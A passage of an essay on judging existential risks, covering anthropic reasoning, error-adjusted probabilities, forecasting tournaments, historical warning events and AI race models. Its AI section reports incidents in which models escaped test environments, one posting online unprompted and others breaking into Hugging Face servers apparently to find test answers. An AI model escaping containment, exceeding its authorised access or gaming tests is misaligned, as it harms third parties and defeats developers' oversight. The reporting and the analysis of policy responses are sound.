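Thomas describes this as two effects that cancel out. Survivors tend to observe a lower frequency than the true one, but their survival is also evidence that the true frequency is low. The original argument left out this second effect, which is the same mistake as trusting a positive medical test without asking how rare the disease is.

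He also imagines Jill, an observer on Mars who studies the Earth. Nothing that happened on Earth could have prevented her from existing, so no selection effect distorts her view. She sees Jack on Earth, counts the planet's past eruptions, and uses their frequency to estimate the probability of an eruption. Jack has the same geological evidence. The only thing he knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack, and it's hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

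The comparison with ordinary survivorship bias is misleading because nobody picked the Earth for having survived. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who all eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are no evidence for the diet, because she chose them for being old. If she had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, their long lives would be excellent evidence for it.

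Before Thomas, Toby Crisford had also doubted the shadow. He concluded in a forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, that the naive estimate is probably fine, though he worried that so many clever people disagreed with him. One way to recover the shadow is to assume that the universe contains so many planets that somebody was bound to survive somewhere, and that each person should reason as if drawn at random from those alive at this date. Survival is then no evidence about *P*. In the example, 39% of the survivors on dangerous planets find exactly one eruption, compared with 10% on safer planets, so under these assumptions a person who finds one should think their planet is probably dangerous.

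Philosophers have not settled whether it is ever right to reason like this. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes two rival principles. Under the first, people should treat themselves as a random sample from some population of observers, but there is no agreement on which population. Under the second, people should favour theories that make their own existence more likely, which commits them to believing that the universe contains very many observers before they have looked at the evidence. The paper proposes a compromise in which the choice of population makes no real difference as long as the population is large enough. It gives only an informal argument for this, but if it is right, the compromise counts against the anthropic shadow, which needs a population restricted to the people alive now. Thomas also admits that his answer depends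 on a disputed view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances.

The original argument fails because it leaves out evidence that survivors plainly have. The version with many planets is consistent, but it requires us to ignore that *this* planet survived, and I see no good reason given for doing so.

The outcome makes very little difference in practice. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their own limits for this bias and found that if intelligence arises by a single lucky step, the limits rise by less than a factor of two. The record would be worthless only if intelligence always took close to 200,000 years to arise, and they think biology leaves more room for chance than that. Thomas says that no correction is needed even then. The physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the problem in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). They considered events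 that would destroy whole planets and used the Earth's rather late formation, instead of its survival, to show that such events happen less than once in a billion years. By Thomas's account, their method gives a minimum average interval of 2.5 billion years at the usual 95% level, compared with the 4.5 billion obtained by dividing the age of the universe by three.

### An estimate is only as good as its argument

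Physicists might cause some of the events Tegmark and Bostrom had in mind. Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva started in 2008, a few people feared that it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists replied that the chance was negligible. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1.

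Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number literally. When a report gives the probability of a catastrophe, it really gives the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the argument's being sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose the report's estimate is one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it does, the catastrophe is unlikely, so we give it a one in a thousand chance of happening in that case. The probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is then about one in a billion, and the probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in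 a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

One in a thousand is, if anything, too low an estimate of how often experts get things wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results.

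They divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The calculation can be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one team used imperial units and another metric. The model can leave out something important. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about six megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had assumed that one form of lithium in it would do nothing. The underlying theory can also be wrong, in which case every model based on it may be wrong too.

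If a report on a moderate risk is flawed, it could just as easily have overstated the risk as understated it. But when the claimed probability is one in a billion, the true probability can be only slightly lower and could be much higher, so allowing for mistakes will almost certainly raise the estimate. For the same reason, the correction barely matters for larger estimates. If we think there's a 1% chance that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made a serious error, and that the annual risk would then be 1 in 10,000, their limit of 1 in 87,000 becomes about 1 in 80,000.

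The weak point is the second figure of one in a thousand, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Studies of retractions can't be used to estimate it, and the answer depends on it almost entirely. If it is one in a million, the total in the example falls to about two in a billion. A proof that a new toaster won't destroy the world may well contain a mistake, but the toaster would still be no threat to the world. Without some independent reason to fear the event, the formula could give a one-in-a-million risk for any imagined catastrophe.

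The collider gave at least a little reason to worry, since it was built to create conditions that no laboratory had created before. Suppose we are extremely generous to the physicists and allow only a one in a million chance of a flaw in their reasoning, and a one in a million chance of disaster if there is a flaw. The combined probability is one in a trillion, which is reassuring but still 10²⁸ times Mangano's figure.

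It helps to have a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both fail only one time in a million, and the risk in the original example drops from one in a million to about two in a billion. Physicists had such an argument in 1983, when Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays have been producing more violent collisions than any accelerator's for billions of years, without visible harm. Ćirković and colleagues called this argument partly misleading, since nobody would be here to notice if the harm had been done. If Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, that objection fails and the physicists' case is stronger than its critics allowed.

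### The forecasting tournament

Where there is no long record or trusted theory, the remaining option is to ask people who have thought about the question. The largest attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease took part.

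Rewarding accuracy was a problem because only people who predicted that humanity would survive to 2100 could ever collect the reward. For the distant questions, the organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting what others would say and for writing arguments that improved others' forecasts. Participants worked first alone, then in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

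The gap between the groups at the end was large. The figures in the first two rows come from *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction from natural events other than disease | about 0.004% | about 0.004% |

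The two groups agreed about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, for which there is a record going back millions of years. Their estimate is well below the limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from the history of the genus *Homo* (about 0.009% over the same period). They differed by a factor of eight on AI, for which there is practically no record.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence" between the participants after four months of paid argument. Some of them may not have tried very hard, since they had dozens of questions to answer and little time for each. But even a perfect debate might not have closed the gap. Under Bayes's rule, people who agree on what a piece of evidence means multiply their odds by the same factor. Suppose an expert at 6% and a superforecaster at 1% both accept evidence that multiplies the odds of extinction by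 ten. The expert goes to 39% and the superforecaster to 9%, so the gap between them grows from 5 percentage points to 30, even though they agree about what the evidence shows.

Such people disagree about where to start. Some start from the fact that species rarely die out within a given century and that most predictions of doom have been wrong, and they want strong evidence before changing their estimate. Others start from how a particular technology might go wrong, and they find no step that looks impossible. The experts may also have chosen their field because they were already worried, while the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody knows whether that skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

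The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, nine of them superforecasters. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The groups were much closer on the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance that AI would do humanity enormous harm and the worried group 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon such harm might come, which makes it more likely that events will eventually settle it.

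The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, 38 out of 172, on subjects including renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks. It found that the superforecasters and the experts had been about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

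That result favours the experts a little, since the expectation of slow progress was one of the main reasons for thinking AI would be harmless this century. But a forecaster can be wrong about how fast a technology will improve and still be right that people will control it. The people who did best on the short-term questions were also about as worried about extinction as the rest, so their record doesn't help us choose between 1% and 6%.

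## Has a lesser disaster ever made people act against a greater one?

The forecasters in the tournament couldn't settle their dispute about extinction by argument, but a smaller disaster might settle it while extinction could still be prevented. A warning event, often called a "warning shot", is a lesser disaster or near miss that could alert people to a greater one. Some people who worry about extinction more or less count on a warning shot, because they expect governments to do little until something goes badly wrong.

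Past events can help us judge whether that hope is reasonable. The First World War, the bombing of Hiroshima, a comet's collision with Jupiter and a recent series of AI incidents all drew attention to something worse. For each, it matters what people already knew, what the event added, what people did in response, and whether they kept it up.

### The war that was supposed to end civilisation

A few people worried about air warfare before 1914. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years, and in H. G. Wells's novel *The War in the Air* (1908) air raids bring down civilisation. But according to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, the public showed no such fear until just after the First World War, when nearly every commentator in the West began to worry that the next war would destroy civilisation.

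The war had killed about nine million soldiers, mostly with artillery and machine guns, while German air raids on Britain had killed only about 1,400 people. People who feared bombing were therefore extrapolating from a small sample, having just learned how many people an industrial country could kill. In a parliamentary debate in 1932, Clement Attlee, then deputy leader of the Labour opposition, said that unless nations restrained air warfare, "civilisation will be wiped out". Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, predicted the same for Europe.

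British planners tried to put numbers on the danger. In 1937 they expected a German air attack to last 60 days, with 600 tons of bombs falling each day and 50 people killed or injured per ton:

600 × 60 × 50 = 1,800,000

The planners assumed that a third of these people, 600,000, would die. Bombing killed about 43,000 people in Britain during the eight months of the Blitz and about 60,000 in the whole war, so the forecast was at least ten times too high. The figure of 50 per ton came from a few of the worst raids of the previous war, on London in 1917 and 1918. The average for all the raids on Britain in that war was about 16. The Germans also dropped fewer bombs than expected, and many people had left the cities, including about 1.5 million, mostly children, in the official evacuation of September 1939.

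The fear had large effects on policy, but few of them lasted. Governments created the League of Nations and, in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, agreed to limit their warships. In 1925 they signed a protocol against using poison gas in war. A world disarmament conference opened in 1932, but Germany walked out the next year. Japan renounced the naval treaty, and its limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did mostly keep to the gas ban, though probably as much from fear of retaliation as because of the protocol.

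Britain also prepared for the war it had failed to prevent. In 1935 its scientists showed that radio waves could detect an approaching aircraft, and within five years a chain of radar stations was helping fighter pilots intercept German bombers. But the same fear of bombing may have made the government too willing to give in to Hitler. After meeting him in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain told his cabinet that he had flown home over London and imagined a German bomber on the same course.

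Palladium is sceptical of nearly all predictions of technological doom. It points out that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets. That is a good reason to think people were wrong about bombers. But they were right that weapons would go on getting more destructive, since a single bomb destroyed a city thirteen years after Baldwin's speech.

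### Hiroshima as a lesson

In early July 1945, about two weeks before the first atomic test, the physicist Leo Szilard was collecting signatures for a petition against using the bomb on Japan without warning. Teller (1945), in *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request*, explained why he wouldn't help. He saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon, and thought the only hope was to get the facts to the public, who might then realise that they could not survive another war. He wrote that "actual combat use might even be the best thing" for convincing them of this.

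Other advisers thought so too. In June 1945 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that without a military demonstration it might be impossible to convince the world that lasting security required national sacrifices. Stimson reported in 1947 that James Conant, the president of Harvard, had given him a similar reason for using the bomb, that nothing else would awaken the world to the need to abolish war. By then the bombing needed defending, so Conant may have been making his motives sound nobler than they were. Compton's letter is better evidence because he wrote it before the bombing.

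The report Compton was forwarding argued the opposite. A committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck wanted to explode the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. The United States could then say that it had such a weapon, had not used it, and was ready to give it up if others would. Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power*, quote the committee's warning that nobody would trust a country to abolish such a weapon by agreement after it had secretly built one and suddenly used it. *‘Oppenheimer’, the bomb, and arms control, then and now* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) quotes the warning that a surprise attack would "precipitate the race of armaments".

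Stimson asked four leading scientists, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, who answered that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Their answer did not address the main reason Franck's committee had wanted a demonstration, which was to prevent an arms race after the war. No one had seriously tried to design a demonstration, either. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, notes that the project put enormous effort into making the bombs deadlier and none into using them to end the war without bloodshed. Teller came to regret this, and wrote in his memoirs that the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and told President Truman.

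The officials in charge understood what was at stake before Hiroshima. In April 1945 Stimson told Truman that "modern civilization might be completely destroyed", according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Hiroshima and the World*. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists proposals for international control by the physicist Niels Bohr in July 1944 and by two of the project's leaders, Vannevar Bush and Conant, that September. So people understood how severe the danger was before there was a working bomb, but they were a small group sworn to secrecy.

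The public learned of the danger from the atomic bombing of Japan. Winston Churchill said that another world war would now mean "the destruction of all regulated life", as quoted in Literary Hub's *From Triumph to Terror*. A year later John Hersey described the experiences of six survivors in The New Yorker. According to Bunk, his article had a huge impact on how Americans saw the weapons. But the bombing also looked like a success. In a Gallup poll of August 1945, reported by American Heritage, 85% of Americans approved of it. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* accepted that the bomb had saved lives by ending the war, but warned that leaders might use the same argument the next time.

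### Why international control failed

For about a year, governments discussed plans that would have seemed absurd in 1944. The most ambitious was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* explains that the report concluded inspections alone would not stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It proposed that an international authority take over the world's supply of uranium and thorium, and that the United States give up its bombs once the authority's controls were working.

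In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the United Nations, with penalties for violators that no country could veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban and destroy the weapons and then agree on controls. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm and trust the Soviet Union not to build any. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), one recent study concluded that the Soviet Union saw Baruch's plan as an attempt to cement American power. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year, and the first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949.

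Teller and Conant had expected the bombing to frighten all countries in the same way. It frightened Stalin too, but mainly of the United States. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he set up a special committee under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. Even American support for control was weaker than it looked. In a summary reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that existentially dangerous technology can win broad support for radical schemes, but that the support may be "tenuous and cynical".

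The Franck Report had predicted an arms race, and one followed. But Stalin's spies had told him about the bomb before Hiroshima, so he might have built his own whatever the Americans did. Von Hippel and Yoshida, who are sympathetic to the report, doubt that a demonstration and an offer of international control would have stopped him.

In July 1946, while the United Nations was discussing Baruch's plan, the United States held a demonstration of sorts. It exploded two atomic bombs among empty warships at Bikini Atoll and invited journalists and foreign observers, including two from the Soviet Union. The first bomb missed its aiming point and sank only five ships. William Laurence, the New York Times reporter who had watched the bombing of Nagasaki, wrote that the public's awe had largely given way to relief. Researchers asked Americans the same questions in June and August, before and after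 the tests, and found that opinions had changed very little. A test on old ships was not the solemn offer that Franck's committee had in mind, and everyone watching already knew about Hiroshima. Still, like a hurricane that turns away, a bomb that kills nobody may reassure people.

The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki may have had one lasting benefit, a taboo against using nuclear weapons. No country has used one in war since, and the photographs and testimony from the two cities are probably part of the reason. Von Hippel and Yoshida doubt that the taboo would be as strong if nobody had seen what the bomb does to people. Teller had hoped for this effect, though a taboo on use is much less than the abolition of war, and the bombing had killed somewhere between 100,000 and 200,000 people by the end of 1945.

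Most arms control came later. Global Governance Forum (2024) lists test bans, agreements to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit and off the seabed, and treaties that limited and then reduced the US and Soviet arsenals. The first test ban and the hotline between Washington and Moscow both came within a year after the Cuban missile crisis. A near miss seems to have led to more cooperation than the destruction of two cities had, perhaps because it made both governments afraid of the same thing. But they had already been negotiating a test ban for four years before the crisis.

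Much of this arms control is now weakening. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. A few months earlier, President Trump had announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing, which *From Hiroshima to Ukraine* (E-International Relations, 2025) treats as a sign that old competitive habits are returning. Baldus and Branea (2026), in *Staff Reflections*, also describe arms control as eroding.

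### Fearing the bomb and keeping it

The political scientist Matthew Rendall draws more general lessons from this history in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which he summarises in a forum post, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*. When nuclear weapons were new and easiest to get rid of, people disagreed about whether they threatened humanity's existence. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time people broadly agreed that they did, countries had built their defences around the weapons and would have found it very hard to give them up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to control only while its dangers are still unclear.

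A warning event could in principle break the dilemma by making the danger clear early. Hiroshima came within a month of the first test, as early as such an event could, and it still wasn't enough. It proved that one bomb could destroy a city, but not that a war with thousands of much bigger bombs might end civilisation. People had to infer that, and Stalin and Truman could reasonably reach different conclusions.

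Rendall also offers a reason why people tolerate the danger once they recognise it. Nuclear deterrence seems to make major wars rarer, but if it ever fails, the war will be far worse. Suppose the chance of failure is 1% a year. A president in office for four years faces a risk of about 4%, which may look acceptable, but over a century the risk is about 63%. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) argues that each government and each generation may therefore leave the problem to the next, although disaster is inevitable in the long run if nobody acts.

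Surveys from the Cold War and since show that many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war could well kill them, yet most don't name it among their country's biggest problems. In research that Rendall cites, people gave two main reasons: they thought of nuclear war as a worry for the distant future, whereas unemployment was a problem now, and they didn't think they could do anything about nuclear war. A further warning might make the danger seem closer, but it wouldn't convince people that they could do anything about it unless it came with a remedy.

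### A comet hits Jupiter

The response to asteroids is the best example of people acting on a warning, and the event that helped most didn't hurt anyone. By 1990 most scientists in the field accepted that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, and the US Congress asked NASA to study the danger. In 1992 NASA's advisers proposed a network of telescopes to find large asteroids before they hit. The proposal got very little money, and some people laughed at it.

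In July 1994, more than twenty fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter over the course of a week. Astronomers had predicted the collision more than a year earlier, so they were watching through telescopes all over the world. The impacts left dark marks in the clouds, the largest about as wide as the Earth. While the fragments were still falling, a committee of the House of Representatives voted to have NASA catalogue, within ten years, every asteroid and comet over a kilometre wide that crosses the Earth's orbit. In 1998 NASA formally set itself the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids of that size, and reached it around 2011. None of the asteroids it found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

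The comet was only one cause, since the plan already existed and the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out in 1998. But it let anyone see in a photograph what scientists had calculated, without anybody having to live through it.

Progress on smaller asteroids has been slower. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those over 140 metres by 2020, but at first provided almost no extra money for the search. By 2025 astronomers had found a little under half. On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured some 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. It came from the direction of the Sun, and nobody had detected it beforehand.

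Spending on the search roughly doubled, from about $20 million in 2012 to $40 million in 2014, although President Obama also wanted to capture an asteroid for other reasons. The United Nations endorsed a proposal for an international warning network and a group to plan space missions. Experts had been preparing the proposal for years and happened to be presenting it in the week of the explosion. In 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, in the first test of a way to deflect asteroids.

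The network had its first real alarm in January 2025, when the chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in December 2032 passed 1%. The asteroid was about 60 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city but not to threaten humanity. The network issued its first official notification, and astronomers obtained time on the largest telescopes. The estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February and was below 0.01% six days later.

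When an asteroid is going to miss, astronomers should expect the estimated chance of impact to rise and then collapse. Suppose they know only that it will pass somewhere along a line 100 Earth diameters long, that every point on the line is equally likely, and that the Earth is on it. The chance of impact is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 32 Earth diameters and the Earth is still on it, the chance is 3.1%. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. People who didn't know this could have taken the affair for a false alarm, but the agencies had published their estimates every day and explained in advance that the number would probably rise before it fell.

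Preventing impacts was unusually easy in other ways too. For years, the search cost only a few million dollars annually. No company or army profits from letting asteroids hit the Earth, and a country that looks for them doesn't fall behind its rivals. NASA needed only a budget, whereas the League of Nations and Baruch's authority needed every great power to give something up.

### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

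In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that people worried about AI should not expect a moment when everybody agrees it is time to act. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would match people at most intellectual tasks.) He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill in questionnaires in a waiting room, then let smoke pour in through a vent.

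Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When a student sat with two of the experimenters' assistants, who had been told to ignore it, only 10% did. In groups of three real participants, someone reported it 38% of the time. If each of the three had been as likely to act as a student alone, the figure would have been 1 − 0.25³, or 98%. The samples were small, with only eight groups of three, but the difference is very large. Each student apparently looked at the others, saw them staying calm, and concluded there was nothing to worry about.

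Yudkowsky argued that people can often see smoke before a fire alarm sounds, but the alarm lets them leave without looking foolish because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He thought no sign of approaching AGI would do this. Experts would keep disagreeing, each new achievement would seem less impressive once a machine had managed it, and anyone who took the danger seriously would still risk embarrassment.

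The AI researcher Katja Grace replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that real fire alarms don't work this neatly. People often ignore them, and those who do leave may just want to escape the noise or be glad of an excuse to go. She thought groups could also overcome their paralysis in other ways, such as when evidence accumulated or a respected person spoke first. If so, people who want a response can create something that serves the same purpose as an alarm instead of waiting for one.

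Events since 2017 support Grace on this point. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. After that, people had less reason to feel foolish for mentioning the risk. But this did not stop most of the signatories who were building AI from continuing to build it.

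### From ignored incidents to Hugging Face

Lesser AI incidents began to accumulate in late 2025. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay in the newsletter Digital Spirits, reviews the ones its author thinks should have alarmed people but mostly didn't.

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its model Claude to do 80–90% of the work in several successful intrusions. The report made front pages, but the main response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December and February somebody used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April Anthropic disclosed that a new model had escaped its test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. On 1 July a security firm described what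 it thought was the first ransomware attacker to run entirely on AI.

Then, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, OpenAI didn't notice for several days. Anthropic then checked its own records and found three similar incidents.

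This time officials reacted. On 3 August the leaders of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity summoned OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve all relevant data. The Digital Spirits essay attributes the difference partly to how much the story sounded like science fiction and partly to who told it. The companies themselves said these incidents mattered, whereas Anthropic had described the April escape in a 244-page document that few people read.

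Who publicised the incidents can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had also publicised the Chinese attacks in November. The incidents were also warnings of different dangers. In the Chinese and Mexican cases, people used AI to commit crimes. At Hugging Face, nobody had told the agents to attack the company, so the incident bore more directly on whether developers can control what they build. Officials who dismissed one report may also have found the fifth harder to ignore.

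Not everyone was alarmed. When Platformer's columnist wrote about the incident on Bluesky, some readers told him it was a marketing stunt, and others said a machine without intentions was nothing to fear. The replies he received are not a representative sample of public opinion, and he discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Companies tended to see the incident as a reason to do what they already wanted. Because of restrictions on the hacking abilities of the best American models, Hugging Face had been unable to use them to defend itself and had turned to Chinese models that anyone can download. Within days Nvidia, which sells chips to all sides, launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open models as a security tool.

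OpenAI did more. Its own rules require it to halt development of any model with "critical" hacking abilities until it has adequate safeguards. Platformer asked whether the models in the attack had such abilities and got no answer. In August, however, the company said it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

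The best evidence on the public comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and mid-August, in which participants reacted to arguments for regulating AI. The first round's script relied on warnings from people such as Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In the second round, the researchers replaced these warnings with the story of Hugging Face, and both groups began to find catastrophic risks plausible.

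This fits the idea that people need a real event before they believe in a worse one. But the researchers changed other parts of the script at the same time, the groups were small, and the purpose was to find messages that worked. A poll that asked a large sample the same question before and after July would be much better evidence. Most participants had never heard of the incident, even though governments had responded to it, and their reaction changed only when the researchers told them the true story. Even in the first round, participants supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

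### Would a warning change anyone's incentives?

A warning can convince everybody and still change nothing if each country or company thinks it must keep up with its rivals. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models such a race mathematically and applies the model to AGI. He concludes that disasters short of extinction will not slow the race.

A simple example with invented numbers illustrates the main idea. Suppose two countries are racing to deploy an AGI that has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, whichever of them deploys it. If it works, the country that deploys first gains 100 and the other gains nothing. If it fails, both lose the same large amount, *D*. A country can therefore expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × *D* if it deploys first, and −0.1 × *D* if its rival does.

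| Cost of catastrophe (*D*) | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy first | Advantage of deploying first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −10 | −100 | 90 |
| 10,000 | −910 | −1,000 | 90 |

The catastrophe is ten times worse in the second row, but the advantage of going first is still 90, because a country suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it. The term 0.1 × *D* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. So a warning event that convinced both governments *D* was much larger than they had thought would give neither a reason to stop. In both rows the expected result of deploying is negative, so both countries would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the conditions under which countries deploy anyway the "suicide region", and this region grows as *D* grows.

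This result depends on the assumption that holding back does nothing to reduce the risk. Suppose instead that a country that holds back lets its rival take a little more care, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 10% to 8%. The advantage of going first is then 90 − 0.02 × *D*, which is 70 when *D* is 1,000 but −110 when *D* is 10,000. A selfish government should wait in the second case, so a warning that raised its estimate of *D* from 1,000 to 10,000 would change its decision.

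Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion with a model of this second kind. Two countries each choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing, which is as safe as possible. If they think losing control would be bad enough, pausing is the best choice for each, whatever the other does. If they think it would be somewhat less bad, each will pause only if it trusts the other to. It is also possible that the leading country is frightened enough to pause, while the one behind sees its chance and keeps racing. A warning could therefore do harm if it frightened only the leader.

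Roussel and colleagues think perceptions of the danger are rising, and cite polls and open letters as evidence. These reflect the views of the public and researchers, which governments may not share. In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face incident, President Trump was still declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The paper also argues that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, Tan's model starts too late, because it assumes the race is already under way.

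Tan's model describes 1946 quite well. Both governments knew that a nuclear war would be a disaster for everyone, and each still preferred having the bomb to trusting the other. The model does less well with OpenAI, which paused some of its training without any promise from its rivals to do the same. The two-week pause was a small sacrifice, and OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation or its systems. But the model can also explain the pause through private liability, one of Tan's own remedies. This is a penalty that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system, so it doesn't cancel out as a shared loss does. The attorneys general who ordered OpenAI to keep its records were taking a first step towards such a penalty. A disaster that everybody suffers equally may leave a race unchanged, but the incident at Hugging Face had a specific victim and a company that could be blamed.

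## When is it reasonable to wait for more evidence?

Governments that act before they have enough evidence sometimes act against dangers that don't exist. In October 2002 President George W. Bush argued that the United States could not wait for final proof that Iraq was building nuclear weapons, because the proof might be a mushroom cloud. UN inspectors returned to Iraq the next month and by March 2003 had found no sign that it had revived its nuclear programme, but the United States invaded anyway. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. The war and the fighting that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

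People who warn of existential catastrophes say that proof may come too late. They may be right, but anyone can say this about any danger, real or imaginary, so it can't on its own justify a precaution that requires large sacrifices. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, waiting would have done little harm, because weapons inspectors were already there and learning more every week.

### Failed prophecies and false alarms

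Predictions of catastrophe have a poor record. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected the world to end on 22 October 1844. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but famines in that decade killed a few million, partly because farmers had begun to plant better varieties of wheat and rice. In a 2005 review of two books on catastrophe, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener says the "limits-to-growth" school of the 1970s made a similar mistake by overlooking how rising prices lead people to use less of a scarce resource, and how institutions change.

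Suppose that 100 independent prophecies of human extinction each had a 1% chance of coming true. The chance that all of them would fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so it would not be surprising if they all did. If each had a 10% chance, the chance that all of them would fail is only about 1 in 38,000. A long record of failed prophecies is therefore a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, but not much of a reason to dismiss a 1% risk.

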